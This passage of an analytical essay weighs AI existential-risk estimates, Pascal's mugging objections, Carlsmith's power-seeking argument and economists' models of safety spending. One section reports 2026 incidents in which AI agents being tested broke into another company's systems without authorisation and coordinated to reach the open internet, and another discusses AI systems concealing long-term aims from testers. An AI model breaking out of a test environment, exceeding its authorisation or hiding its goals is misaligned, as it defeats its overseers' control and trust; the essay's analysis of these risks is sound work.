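The point about size is hard to dispute, because even if Brennan's 1% were a thousand times too high, the true risk would be 1 in 100,000, still above Lewis's cautious threshold of one in a million. The conclusion about regulation needs more support, because it also depends on how much a rule would reduce the risk.

### When "Pascalian" means "without evidence"

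A probability can be ordinary in size and still be groundless. If a stranger tells you there is a 10% chance that your house will burn down tonight, you will want to know how he arrived at the figure. In an online discussion of Pascal's mugging and AI, one participant suggested that many sceptics have this problem in mind when they call the argument about AI risk Pascalian. Pascal's reader needs only the argument, not a record of what God has done. Sceptics object to laws and political campaigns that likewise seem to rest on reasoning and personal belief, without an empirical track record. Telling them that the probability is 10% doesn't answer the objection, because they doubt the number itself.

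The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this objection in a July 2024 essay on why estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They argued that no set of past events resembles the arrival of superhuman AI closely enough to provide a probability, and that nobody has a theory of AI that would let them calculate the risk as astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, and they thought that putting a number on a hunch only makes it look more precise.

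They also doubted that a good forecasting record helps with very rare events. Suppose a forecaster always gives a 1 in 100 chance to events whose true chance is 1 in 1,000. Under a common scoring rule that squares the error, this tenfold exaggeration worsens the average score by less than 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a tournament would need an enormous number of such questions to expose it. Their last objection, a political one, was that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that one group's private estimate is not such a reason.

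The argument about scoring seems right, and it counts against the superforecasters' 0.38% as much as against the specialists' 3%. But a legislature that ignores both figures and does nothing is treating the risk as too small to matter, and nobody can check that judgement against past cases either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that suit a wide range of estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. This is sensible advice, though it rules out costly measures that would be justified only if the risk were as high as many researchers think.

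Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses and that people's wishes influence them. In her book *Prophecy*, she argues that forecasts of AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless". The newspaper's examples include a 2023 estimate by nine forecasters, who gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, and the tournament's 0.38% for extinction by 2100. These estimates are for different events with deadlines a century apart, so disagreement explains only part of the gap. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which she couldn't say if we were entirely clueless. Separately, she fears that forecasts will frighten people into handing power to anyone who promises to keep them safe, including the executives who are taking the risks.

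Someone can reject every published percentage and still want people to work on the problem. A September 2026 commentary in Talking Points Memo, for example, compares the percentages to late-night dormitory talk and objects that most AI researchers know little about the fields where they imagine the disaster starting. Its writer still accepts that extinction may be "a very real risk", but he would rather people considered disasters they can analyse, such as an AI that takes over the electricity grid in the Pacific Northwest and locks everyone else out.

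### Would a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

A calculation may still settle the matter when there are no past cases to count. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, an article from September 2026, gives an example from 1942, when physicists working towards the atomic bomb wondered whether an explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction would not release energy faster than the air could lose it, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

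The article recommends the same discipline for AI. Almost any sacrifice looks acceptable when weighed against extinction, but we can infer little about a disaster's probability from its severity. This is a fair warning to anyone who answers doubts about the probability by pointing to the stakes, as the mugger does.

The physicists, however, had a well-tested theory of how nuclei react and how hot gases lose energy. Researchers have no such theory of how a very capable AI will behave, so the example is a better argument for research than for confidence that the danger is small. Even with their theory, Konopinski and two colleagues wrote in a 1946 report that the complexity of the argument made further work "highly desirable". Ord points out that in a later calculation American scientists overlooked a reaction involving lithium, and their 1954 hydrogen bomb test released about two and a half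 times the energy they had predicted. When a calculation gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be far larger.

The people who wanted to explode the atomic bomb checked before the test whether it would ignite the atmosphere, rather than leaving those who were worried to prove that it would. If AI companies followed their example, they would have to produce evidence that a system was safe before building it. The slogan "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is therefore awkward for anyone who wants to dismiss the risk. It is extraordinary to claim that AI will kill everyone, but it is also extraordinary to claim to know that machines more capable than people carry less than a one in a million chance of disaster.

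### How low the bar should be

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they treat chest pain as a possible heart attack, even though many cases turn out to be harmless. Price, a philosopher, was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He thought its editors had no grounds for anything like the certainty needed to dismiss the risk.

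Price compares their attitude with NASA's before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management claimed to aim for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted estimated the actual rate at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests starting from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept for the whole species.

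A 10% risk is a million times higher than Price's limit of 1 in 10 million. Even if the researchers had exaggerated the risk a thousandfold, it would be 1 in 10,000, which is still a thousand times higher than the limit. Dismissing the risk by Price's standard therefore requires more than showing that the surveys are unreliable.

Price considers the objection that the Challenger engineers had objective probabilities and AI researchers don't. He answers that the difference is one of degree, since the engineers had no large statistical trials either. He adds that people who manage risks often have to use rough and disputed estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. He also considers the objection from Pascal's mugging that, if the probability needed to justify precautions falls as the possible harm grows, anyone can justify forbidding anything by imagining a large enough harm. Price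 calls this a reasonable point but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities "are very far from tiny".

The second answer works only if the first does, because the size of a claimed probability doesn't matter if the claim has no basis. Price relies on experts' warnings as evidence, and his own example shows that such warnings are most valuable when they come from people like the Challenger engineers, who had designed the booster and could explain how it would fail. Some AI researchers can explain part of what they fear in similar detail, but none has yet worked with the systems that most of the warnings are about. Some proposed remedies may also need a stronger case than is needed to take the danger seriously.

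Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, has argued against both false reassurance and excessive alarm. Around 2000, he criticised colleagues who said that collider experiments were safe from the "strangelets" that later featured in Posner's calculation. One of their upper bounds on the chance of destroying the Earth was 2 × 10⁻⁵, which allows more than 100,000 expected deaths. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) also worries that one Pascal's mugging after another could overwhelm sensible decisions. Before accepting an argument from expected value, he wants at least a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact and a search for other hypotheses with expected values as high.

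Each requirement blocks one of the mugger's moves. He can't supply a lower bound on the chance that he will keep his promise, an upper bound stops him from raising it, and the search would turn up the stranger who rewards people for refusing. The collider and mugger cases also show that a claim of safety needs an upper bound on the probability of disaster, while a request for money to prevent a disaster needs a lower bound. In the argument about AI, neither side has a bound that the other accepts, and the surveys can't provide one because the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 100%.

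Kent applies his test to his own proposal that physicists look for laws beyond quantum theory while humans still direct research, in case such laws make computers, and therefore AI, much more powerful. He puts the chance of such a technological revolution in the medium term at about 1%. He says the case would still hold if his credences were a thousand times smaller, unless avoiding Pascal's mugging turns out to require counting the impact as smaller. A case for AI safety that counts only the 8 billion people now alive easily meets his second requirement. The first is harder to meet, and the third requires comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and with the harm that delaying useful technology might cause.

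### Three meanings of "unfalsifiable"

Critics often call claims about AI catastrophe unfalsifiable, but they can mean very different things. They may mean that no observation could ever count for or against a claim, as with an undetectable spirit, in which case the claim is beyond evidence. They may mean that only extinction itself could test the claim, when nobody could use the answer. Or they may mean that there are too few past cases to give a frequency. The first crewed flight of a new rocket has no frequency data either, but engineers can still test its engines on the ground.

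*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out an argument in enough detail for readers to check which complaint applies to which part. The argument concerns AI systems with advanced abilities that make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help them. Carlsmith, a philosopher, chose 2070 as the deadline so that he and many readers could expect to see his claims "falsified or confirmed". He gave each of six premises a rough credence, assuming the earlier ones were true.

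| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Evidence before a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | Abilities of existing systems |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Behaviour of companies and governments |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | Experiments, which may not carry over to later systems |
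| 4. Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller incidents |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | How well people contain smaller failures |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Mostly moral argument |

Multiplied together, the credences give about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

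The first two premises can be tested in ordinary ways, and the psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander debated the first in 2026. Pinker objected that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied by pointing to failed predictions. By his account, when early language models couldn't work out that two trophies plus one makes three, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, but GPT-4 soon did. Alexander also cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores.

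This is good evidence that AI will continue to become more capable, but not that its progress will continue well past the human level. It also doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments. A brilliant system might still need laboratories, factories and time before it could overpower anyone, which is a reason to doubt the fifth premise.

The third premise is partly testable, since researchers can try to train systems that stay within their instructions and see how often they fail. But it also covers more capable systems in situations nobody has yet created. A terrible disaster could confirm the fourth and still leave survivors to learn from it. The fifth cannot be fully tested before the event. On the sixth, AI systems might make good use of the future after taking it from us, and no experiment could settle whether that would be acceptable. Only that part of the sixth premise is beyond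 observation, and the sixth is the premise that the fewest people dispute.

All six premises lack frequency data, so the result is very sensitive to judgement. Lowering the third, fourth and fifth credences to 20% each cuts the total to about 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' figure for extinction. At 80% each, the total rises to about 25%. Neither set of credences is outlandish, yet one total is more than sixty times the other. Sceptics are right that nobody should base a policy on the difference between 5% and 10%. But bringing the total down to one in a million would take a credence of only 10% in each of the six premises, and Carlsmith's argument covers just one route to catastrophe.

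Survival until 2070 wouldn't refute an estimate of 5%, because someone who gives that figure expects to survive. Bolder claims are easier to check. If the companies are still racing without regulation in 2029 and everyone is alive, Williams's 70% will look too high. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Homeland Security News Wire uses his warning as an example of an extraordinary claim, but by late 2027 we should know much more about whether he was right.

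### AI agents that exceeded their authorisation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without the testers' knowledge. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. According to Insider.gr, later reports by OpenAI and METR, an independent research group, described gaps in OpenAI's testing procedures and how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet.

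The incidents are direct evidence that existing systems can make and carry out plans that nobody authorised, which is part of Carlsmith's first premise. They also show that companies will run such systems before they can monitor them reliably. The evidence for the third premise is more ambiguous. The agents' training didn't stop them from breaking in, but a more secure test might have, and weak security is easier to fix than a system with the wrong goals.

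According to the L.A. Times, the agents broke in to solve a problem. This resembles, on a small scale, the behaviour Carlsmith fears, in which a system seeks access or resources to help it do some other task. It isn't evidence of a lasting aim to control people, and the damage was far less than a trillion dollars. On the fifth premise, the incidents are mildly reassuring. People discovered and publicised them, and by September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about slowing down. Carlsmith had expected early failures to prompt such corrections, but he also warned that they may come too slowly if AI improves very fast or if careful companies fall behind careless ones.

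How much the incidents should change a person's estimate depends on how surprising they would have been if AI were easy to control. If someone starts with Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise and thinks the incidents were three times as likely if it is true than if it is false, that probability rises to 67% and the overall estimate rises from about 5% to 8.6%. If they instead attribute the incidents mainly to the tests' poor security and think they were only one and a half times as likely, the probability rises to 50% and the overall estimate to 6.4%.

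If a summer of break-ins raises the estimated chance of catastrophe, a long quiet period under close monitoring has to lower it. Carlsmith argues that a system with long-term aims might behave well for years, until it had a good chance of success. That is possible, but someone who treats bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of concealment has made the claim of danger unfalsifiable. A quiet period should lower the estimate only slightly if testers cannot detect a system that is hiding its aims, and by more as their methods improve.

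## What prevention is worth to a society and to one person, 2023 to 2026

To decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, a government needs to know how likely the catastrophe is, what the precautions cost and how much of the risk they would remove. Since 2023 several economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much spending is justified, counting only people who are alive now. If they are right, the case for spending on AI safety doesn't depend on Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives or on any position on fanaticism.

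### A ten-year package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter that first circulated in 2023, Shulman and Thornley assess nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together, with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

The risk estimates come mainly from Ord, who gives 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war over the next century. Together these imply about a 17% chance of at least one such catastrophe in a century, or 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a world population of 9 billion. The average American's chance of dying in one within ten years is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car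 accident.

Their package includes vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, a network that searches wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control measures and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit works out as follows:

- 0.1 points × 5/9 × 330 million Americans = about 181,500 lives
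- 181,500 × $7 million a life = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion, discounted at 7% a year for ten years = $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley's assumptions about money are deliberately conservative. They value a statistical life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, whose main figure was $11.8 million in 2021. They use a discount rate of 7%, the highest that federal guidance asks agencies to try, and suppose that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end. Even so, about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, which is more than the package costs.

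The package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. If it were a thousand times less effective than assumed, it would bring $646 million of benefits for $400 billion, and no sensible government would buy it. The argument works like insurance in that an advocate couldn't then justify the package by imagining a larger population, because the number of Americans is known from the census.

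The weakest number in Shulman and Thornley's case for the package is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that match our evidence about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is more realistic. This thought experiment only restates the probability, so someone who doubts the figure will doubt it for the imagined worlds too.

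The evidence is best for pandemics. By their calculation, the measures against pandemics would pay for themselves if they prevented one in five outbreaks as bad as Covid-19, even if no worse disease ever appeared. AI safety has no comparable benefit from preventing smaller disasters, and it accounts for only about $10 billion of the package, so the package could be worth its cost even if the AI work were not. The AI work would have to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 to repay its cost. That is well under 1% of the risk that Ord's estimate implies for the decade, but nobody has shown that $10 billion would achieve it.

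### Leaving the far future out

Counting future generations would make the benefits far larger, but Shulman and Thornley advise against using that argument to persuade governments. Many voters don't believe it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future people never existed. A government that did believe it would have to accept extreme costs for minuscule reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or maintain permanently isolated underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care, and voters would soon vote it out.

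They also think the extra spending would achieve little, because precautions overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then destroys humanity's future. The overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of an outbreak would cut it to 0.5%. So would an early-warning network that halves the chance that an outbreak destroys humanity's future. But if a country already has the network, safer laboratories only cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.25%. The measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test come first, and each makes the more expensive ones less useful.

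Refuges are an exception, since they could save humanity while saving hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund them according to how much citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the budget would be $1.65 billion a year.

Ord replied that concern for the future need not lead to such excesses. Most people who think everyone matters equally, wherever they live, still limit what one country must sacrifice for the rest, and the same limits can protect the present generation. He also pointed out that many moral traditions regard extinction as especially bad without adding up future lives, for instance because it would break a partnership between generations that is thousands of years old. His own proposals were moderate. He had suggested that the world might eventually spend 1% of its income on protecting its future.

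The reply to Ord was that the chapter had criticised one argument, based on the enormous number of people who might live, and that other arguments for caring about the future give a government too little guidance. A finance ministry has to know how much a measure must reduce the risk for each billion dollars it costs. Ord is right that a longtermist can consistently refuse ruinous sacrifices. But the limit then comes from a separate view about fairness or consent, which he doesn't turn into a number officials could use.

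### The Covid benchmark and Jones's rule

The economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with 2020, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of their national income, mostly by staying at home and closing businesses, in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, which suggests that a similar effort might be worthwhile.

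Jones acknowledges that the comparison is only a rough guide, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount to spend. The economist Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, adds that Covid-19 was clearly killing people and that the public knew what its precautions involved. With AI, both the danger and the remedy are harder to describe.

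Jones therefore turns to the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's national income per person, which is about $85,000. How much of that to spend depends on what the spending achieves. His rule is

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1%, so at an effectiveness of 0.01, spending 1% more would lower it to 0.9999%. The value of a life, $10 million, is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and this ratio gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

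For a fuller calculation, he has to specify how the risk responds to much larger sums. His baseline assumes a 1% risk that arrives once, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending the equivalent of one year's national income would halve the removable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75%, and each further year's income would halve it again. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The table shows how the answer changes when one assumption changes.

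| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of national income |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's income removes four-fifths of the removable part | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective measures do not always justify a bigger budget. If spending a year's income removed four-fifths of the removable risk, there would soon be little of it left for further spending to remove.

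The best amount to spend in the model can also be zero, whereas the reasoning in Pascal's mugging always favors paying. It is zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is five times less effective than in the baseline. A 0.1% risk is far from negligible, but the first dollar spent on prevention would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random between 0% and 2% and varying the other assumptions widely. The best amount averaged 8.1% of national income, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs.

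### Ten years of payments

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate it. Ten years of payments at that rate would cost each American about $134,000, but Jones values removing the whole 1% risk at $100,000. At the model's recommended spending, people would therefore pay more to remove a third of the risk than it would be worth to remove all of it.

The most likely explanation is a mismatch of units. The equation values a life at many years of consumption but appears to compare that with the cost of one year's sacrifice, although the sacrifice lasts ten years. Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the value of life by ten, so each result needs a risk ten times higher. Spending 8.3% of income a year would be right for a 5% risk, and 15.8% for a 10% risk. At a 1% risk, the right amount under the baseline would be zero, because the first dollar would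 buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The simpler rule's 1.8% also becomes about 0.18% a year if the country spreads the payments over a decade.

This matters a great deal to someone like Brennan, who put the risk at about 1% when forced to guess. It matters less to people who accept the surveys, in which the typical researcher has put the risk at 5% or 10%. At those risks, the simpler rule gives between 0.9% and 1.8% a year, close to Jones's main conclusion that at least 1% is usually justified.

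The value of a statistical life provides a check that needs no model. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion. A programme is worth its cost if it cuts everyone's risk of death by more than its cost divided by that sum.

| Programme over ten years | Total cost | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| The AI share of Shulman and Thornley's package | $10 billion | 1 in 340,000 |
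| $100 billion a year | $1 trillion | 1 in 3,400 |
| 1% of national income a year | $3 trillion | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 15.8% of national income a year | $47 trillion | about 1 in 70 |

The figure in the first row is lower than the 1 in 65,000 given earlier because it is based on a higher value of life, no discounting of the future and the assumption that a catastrophe would kill everyone. The last row requires cutting the risk by about 1.4 percentage points, which is impossible if the risk is only 1%. The $100 billion a year looks much easier to defend, and Jones called it straightforward to justify in slides from August 2025.

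Actual spending is far below even the smallest of these sums. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times article, cites an estimate that the whole world spent a little over $100 million the year before. Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where Jones teaches, quoted him in January as saying that he couldn't give an exact figure but "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

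### What the money would buy

That conclusion depends on how much each dollar spent reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. In Jones's baseline, the first $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect about twenty times that reduction from the same sum, although their spending would also go towards preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The estimates differ partly because of different assumptions about whether cheap, useful work remains undone. In Jones's model, the risk falls nearly in proportion to spending at first, so the first billion dollars reduces it only slightly more than the hundredth. If hardly anyone has worked on the problem yet, the first billion might reduce it far more.

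A reader made the same complaint in a comment on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than 1,000), a forum post about Jones's estimates. He wrote that the summary seemed to leave out how much risk each dollar removes. He also observed that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse, and he feared that suddenly spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than spending nothing.

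Fire insurance can't start a fire, but safety work might help build the systems it is meant to control, or give a company the confidence to release one too early. Suppose a programme has a 3% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2% chance of causing one. Its benefit is then a third of what its supporters claim. In Jones's model more spending always lowers the risk, so his curve does not account for this.

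It is debatable whether slowing technological progress would reduce existential risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a line of research in which faster progress can reduce the risk by bringing better safety measures sooner. The article also objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. This objection concerns the size of the risk, so a reader who accepts it can use a lower risk estimate in Jones's rule.

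More recent papers address related decisions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines how fast to develop AI when the productivity of safety work is uncertain, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines how to divide computing power. Both questions arise because Jones treats the arrival of AI as settled and asks only how much to spend on making it safer.

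### What countries pay to stop asteroids

The economist Judith Chevalier, commenting on Jones's chapter in the same book, accepted his main conclusion but doubted that governments would act on it. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) looks at what the United States pays to prevent a different disaster that could kill everyone.

She estimates generously that the country has spent $3 billion on planetary defence since 2015. She puts the yearly chance of an asteroid that would be fatal to the United States, or to a large part of it, at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the programme has halved it. Over ten years that saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. Her calculation treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population. Excluding those smaller asteroids raises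 the cost per life to about $1.2 million, which is still low.

In a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it, so public indifference doesn't explain the gap. Chevalier offers other explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. They may also find it hard to judge whether spending on a very improbable disaster is too low, especially when experts disagree about the probability.

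Her most important explanation is that each country has a reason to let another pay, because a country that deflects an asteroid or makes AI safer protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. During the pandemic, by contrast, people who stayed at home protected themselves first, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens.

Governments spend little on asteroid defense, but this is weak evidence about what they ought to spend, since they underspent on pandemics before 2020. Their low spending does undermine the use of the value of a statistical life to estimate what protecting the whole world is worth. That value is based on what people pay to protect themselves, and nobody has observed them paying at the same rate to protect everyone.

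### Slowing down as a premium

So far the cost has been money, but some proposals would slow or stop AI development. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Gans thinks that a dramatic slowdown is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence, and that it won't happen because AI is too valuable. He overlooks the research that Shulman and Thornley want to fund, but he is right that the largest reductions in risk may require giving up something people want.

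Lashkari also points out that Jones's model separates the decision to develop AI from the decision to spend on safety, although most of the safety measures that leading researchers have proposed would also affect development. If a rule required a company to test a system for six months, for example, the company would have to pay the testers, and everyone would wait six months longer for any benefits from the system.

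Delaying advanced AI could do great harm. If AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave people about 7% poorer in every later year. The delay to medicine might matter more. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would halve that number, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or nearly 0.4% of the world's population. A one-year pause that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still be well worth it, because it would save 80 million people in expectation. If it lowered the risk by only 0.1 points, it would save 8 million, fewer than would die because of the delay. Counting years of life instead of lives would make the pause look better, since most people who die are old, unless the same medicine also greatly extended their lives.

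These figures assume that AI would bring the benefits its builders promise, exactly a year late. Someone who doubts those promises should think the premium much lower. The same person may also doubt that AI could become powerful enough to destroy us, which would lower the expected loss from catastrophe as well as the premium.

Jones had studied this trade-off in an earlier article. His 2025 slides summarise a thought experiment in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. If people have Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, they should accept a risk of up to 33% for that growth. If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, the highest acceptable risk drops to 2% or less, because the additional goods add too little to their lives to justify a greater chance of dying. But if AI also halves death rates, even these more cautious people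 should accept a risk of about 25%, because to someone who cares only about living longer, dying from AI is no worse than dying from cancer.

A moderate change in preferences lowers the acceptable risk from 33% to 2%, and the hope of medical cures raises it most of the way back. Neither change depends on the vast number of people who might live in the future. Anyone who counts future generations would accept much less risk, because those generations would lose everything in an extinction and would have got the cures eventually.

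The thought experiment offers a choice between developing AI and doing without it, whereas a pause delays the benefits without giving them up. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a forum post, extended the model to pauses of different lengths. In August 2025 its writer found a mistake in the code and reported that, with the mistake corrected, a pause was the better choice in some cases.

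An insurance customer also knows the premium in advance, but a country that slows down alone can't know how much it will give up, because that depends on what other countries do. Chevalier warns that other countries, especially poorer ones with more to gain from quick growth, might respond by taking more risks. The first country would then give up some of the benefits of AI without making the world much safer. Postponing a decision can still be worthwhile if evidence arrives in the meantime, as it did for the asteroid in 2025. Lashkari suggests that a better model would let society learn about the danger as it decides how fast to go.

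### The taxpayer and the donor

Shulman and Thornley's package would cost each American about $1,210 in tax. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, it would reduce each American's risk of death by an amount worth about $1,960, so a selfish voter should support the tax.

Out of self-interest, the same voter should not donate $1,210 to the government. His gift would buy one part in 330 million of the package, and the effect on his own safety would be worth less than a thousandth of a cent. Shulman and Thornley describe this as a collective action problem, because a safer world is in most people's interest but hardly anyone benefits personally from working for one. A person can therefore consistently think that his government should spend billions on AI safety and that he has no selfish reason to donate anything himself.

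An unselfish donor would also count the cheque's benefits to other Americans, worth about $1,960 in total, but could instead give the money to strangers abroad. Another reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* noted that the most efficient global health charities save a life for about $5,000, a two-thousandth of the figure Jones uses. If the package cuts the chance of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives worldwide at $80,000 each. That is a bargain for a government that routinely pays millions to save one of its own citizens, but a donor who cares equally about everyone now alive would do better to fund the charities. The $10 billion for AI would save lives as cheaply as the charities do only if it cut the risk by at least 1 in 2,500.

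### Adding up small chances

In the April 2026 story, the stranger who offered to fix God's coin toss almost certainly couldn't do it. The post's writer thought most readers had a reasonable chance of making a difference to AI safety, since each is only about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so he did not conclude that working on it is a mugging. But readers are just as close to the president on every other issue, and they seldom change national policy.

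In a better reply, a commenter imagined a huge number of people who each face the stranger's offer. If their payments together would certainly change everyone's fate, it would be foolish for them all to refuse just because each payment has only a tiny chance of mattering. Groups do prevent disasters this way. Lewis gives the example of building inspectors. Any single inspection is very unlikely to prevent a collapse, yet we praise thorough inspectors and would be alarmed if they stopped checking.

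This works only if the small chances add up. A million inspections catch some faulty buildings because the buildings differ, but paying the stranger a million times achieves nothing if he is a fraud, since every payment depends on the same false promise. Research on AI is somewhere between the two. Projects may succeed or fail separately, but they might also share a mistaken idea of how future systems will work, in which case adding more researchers would not help.

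Elections are a clearer example. In an election with *n* voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is roughly between 1/*n* and 10/*n*, depending on how close the race is. With 100 million voters and a close race, that is 1 in 10 million. If the better government would be worth $500 to each of 300 million people, or $150 billion in total, the expected value of the vote is $15,000 to the whole country but only a small fraction of a cent to the voter. Someone who ignored every chance below one in a million would not count this expected benefit as a reason to vote in any election with more than 10 million voters.

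The expected benefit of a vote stays about the same as the country grows, because the chance of deciding the election falls while the number of people affected rises. Past results and a simple model of close races show how these two numbers are related. The mugger's offer seems to have the same structure but lacks that evidence. One participant in the discussion of Lewis's argument proposed that even a tiny probability isn't Pascalian if the evidence for it is robust. A vote easily meets that standard, but there is no comparable model for estimating a researcher's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, whatever its size.

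Others doubted the comparison with voting. Voting also maintains democracy, so it has value even when it doesn't decide the result. Cancer research, another proposed parallel, produces treatments every year that demonstrably work, whereas people in AI safety often can't tell whether they have helped. A career also takes forty years, far more than the hour it takes to vote. A chance of preventing harm that justifies fastening a seat belt may be far too small to justify changing profession.

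### Sharing out a tenth of a percentage point

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman faced that larger decision in 2026. Just after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, he announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He later set up an institute for mathematicians who want to do the same. Gowers joined its advisory panel and explained his decision partly by citing the calculation that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Gowers reports that Tsimerman expects an international treaty to do far more for safety, especially in the short term, but thinks the problem needs "all hands on deck".

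The figure of eight million lives is for the whole group. If 1,000 mathematicians each take part for ten years and share the credit equally, each one's share is 8,000 lives. Someone who stayed in an ordinary job and gave $20,000 a year to the best health charities would save about 40 lives in that time.

| Cut in risk by the whole group | Lives saved by the group | Lives saved by each member | Each member's chance of making a difference |
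|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 8,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 80 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 0.8 | 1 in 10 billion |

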